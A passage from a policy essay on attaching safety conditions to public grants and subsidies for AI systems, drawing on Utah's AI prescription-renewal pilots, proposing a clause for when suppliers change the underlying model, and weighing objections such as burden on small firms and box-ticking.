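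Utah has changed a sampling rule in its earlier pilots, in which AI renews existing prescriptions. One company, Doctronic, originally had to complete 250 checked renewals in total before its AI could act alone. The state now requires 250 for each group of medicines. Under the old rule, 250 checked renewals of blood pressure tablets could have let the AI act alone on a group that doctors had hardly examined. Another company, Legion Health, has to meet a higher standard as supervision loosens. Its AI must agree with clinicians in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which they review beforehand, and in 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

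In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, and the state acknowledged in its reply that 11 of the 14 members had signed the board's letter. The pilot continued, but a working group of the board now comments on proposals before the state approves them. A ministry that subsidises AI for recruitment or lending could ask the relevant regulator for comments before approving proposals.

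### A clause for when the model changes

A risk check describes the model that the inspector tested, and suppliers often replace the model during a subscription. Utah's agreement with Nolla comes close to dealing with this. The company has to follow the methods and safety protocol in its proposal, and any amendment needs written approval and the signatures of all parties. A grant office could be more specific:

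> The supplier must tell the grant office and its customers 14 days before it replaces the underlying model or gives the system a new ability, such as making payments. New abilities stay switched off until the system has passed a fresh risk check. Security fixes may go in at once, with the check to follow within 14 days. The office pays no further instalment until it has the result.

The duty falls on the supplier because a small firm may have no way of knowing that the model has changed. Supplier checks also cost less. If ten suppliers serve all 500 firms and each runs a £5,000 check three times a year, the annual cost is £150,000, or 3% of the first round of grants. If every firm paid £200 for its own check each time, the annual cost would be £300,000. Firms that use the system for high-risk decisions should still test it on their own data, since a shared check can't cover every setting.

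The exception for security fixes prevents known holes from being left open, but a supplier could abuse it by calling a major upgrade a fix. Inspectors can look for this by comparing the system's behaviour before and after the change. They should also vary the test, because a supplier that knows the questions can prepare for them, as an American vendor of health-records software allegedly did. After a major change, the earlier 59 checks are no longer good evidence about the scheme, so the office should draw a new sample.

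### Objections to conditions

Small firms may decide that a grant with conditions isn't worth the trouble. According to neiscenter's *Industrial Policy Conditionality*, badly designed social conditions may make participation too burdensome. Losing small firms would matter because subsidies often change them the most. Criscuolo and colleagues (2019), whom Mazzucato and Rodrik cite, found that Britain's Regional Selective Assistance raised employment mainly at smaller companies, while larger ones took the money without changing much. But there is little evidence that conditions themselves drive small firms away. KfW's loans required certification and site visits, and by early 2022 applications exceeded the budget by more than €5 billion. Conditions therefore need not deter applicants when the reward is large, though the same may not be true of a £2,000 voucher.

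The sensible response is to make compliance easier for small firms without dropping the requirement. An office could let a firm choose between buying an approved product, having its own system tested at the state's expense, and accepting an inspection after three months. Reid, in an article for the Harvard Kennedy School, calls such menus promising but says there is not yet much evidence on how well they work.

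The evidence that conditions lead to box-ticking is much stronger. In the American health-record programme, some doctors collected payments for meeting requirements they could not later show they had met. In Britain, subsidised external wall insulation had widespread faults despite a long chain of certificates. Both cases count against conditions that a firm can satisfy on paper, but much less against unannounced tests of the live system, which a firm can't pass by filing a document. Firms may still prepare only for what inspectors usually test, so a scheme also needs reports of real harm.

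Conditions can also fall behind the technology. The best-known successes, such as South Korea's, came from countries that were catching up with others and knew what they wanted to make. Officials could set export targets because exports are easy to recognise, whatever the product. Nobody can be as sure what a safe AI agent will look like in three years. Mazzucato and Rodrik accept part of this objection, since they think a long list of detailed requirements can stifle innovation. They recommend setting a clear goal and letting firms work out how to reach it.

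A safety condition can specify a result and leave the method open, as ARPA-E did when it asked for energy storage at $100 per kilowatt-hour without saying how to build it. That figure became a norm for later projects. An AI condition could likewise require that an agent never send customer records to an outsider during a test, whatever model it runs on. A condition that prescribed a particular filter would become outdated much faster. Grant terms are also easier to revise than laws. Utah tightened Doctronic's benchmark and removed two medicines from its list while the pilot was still running.
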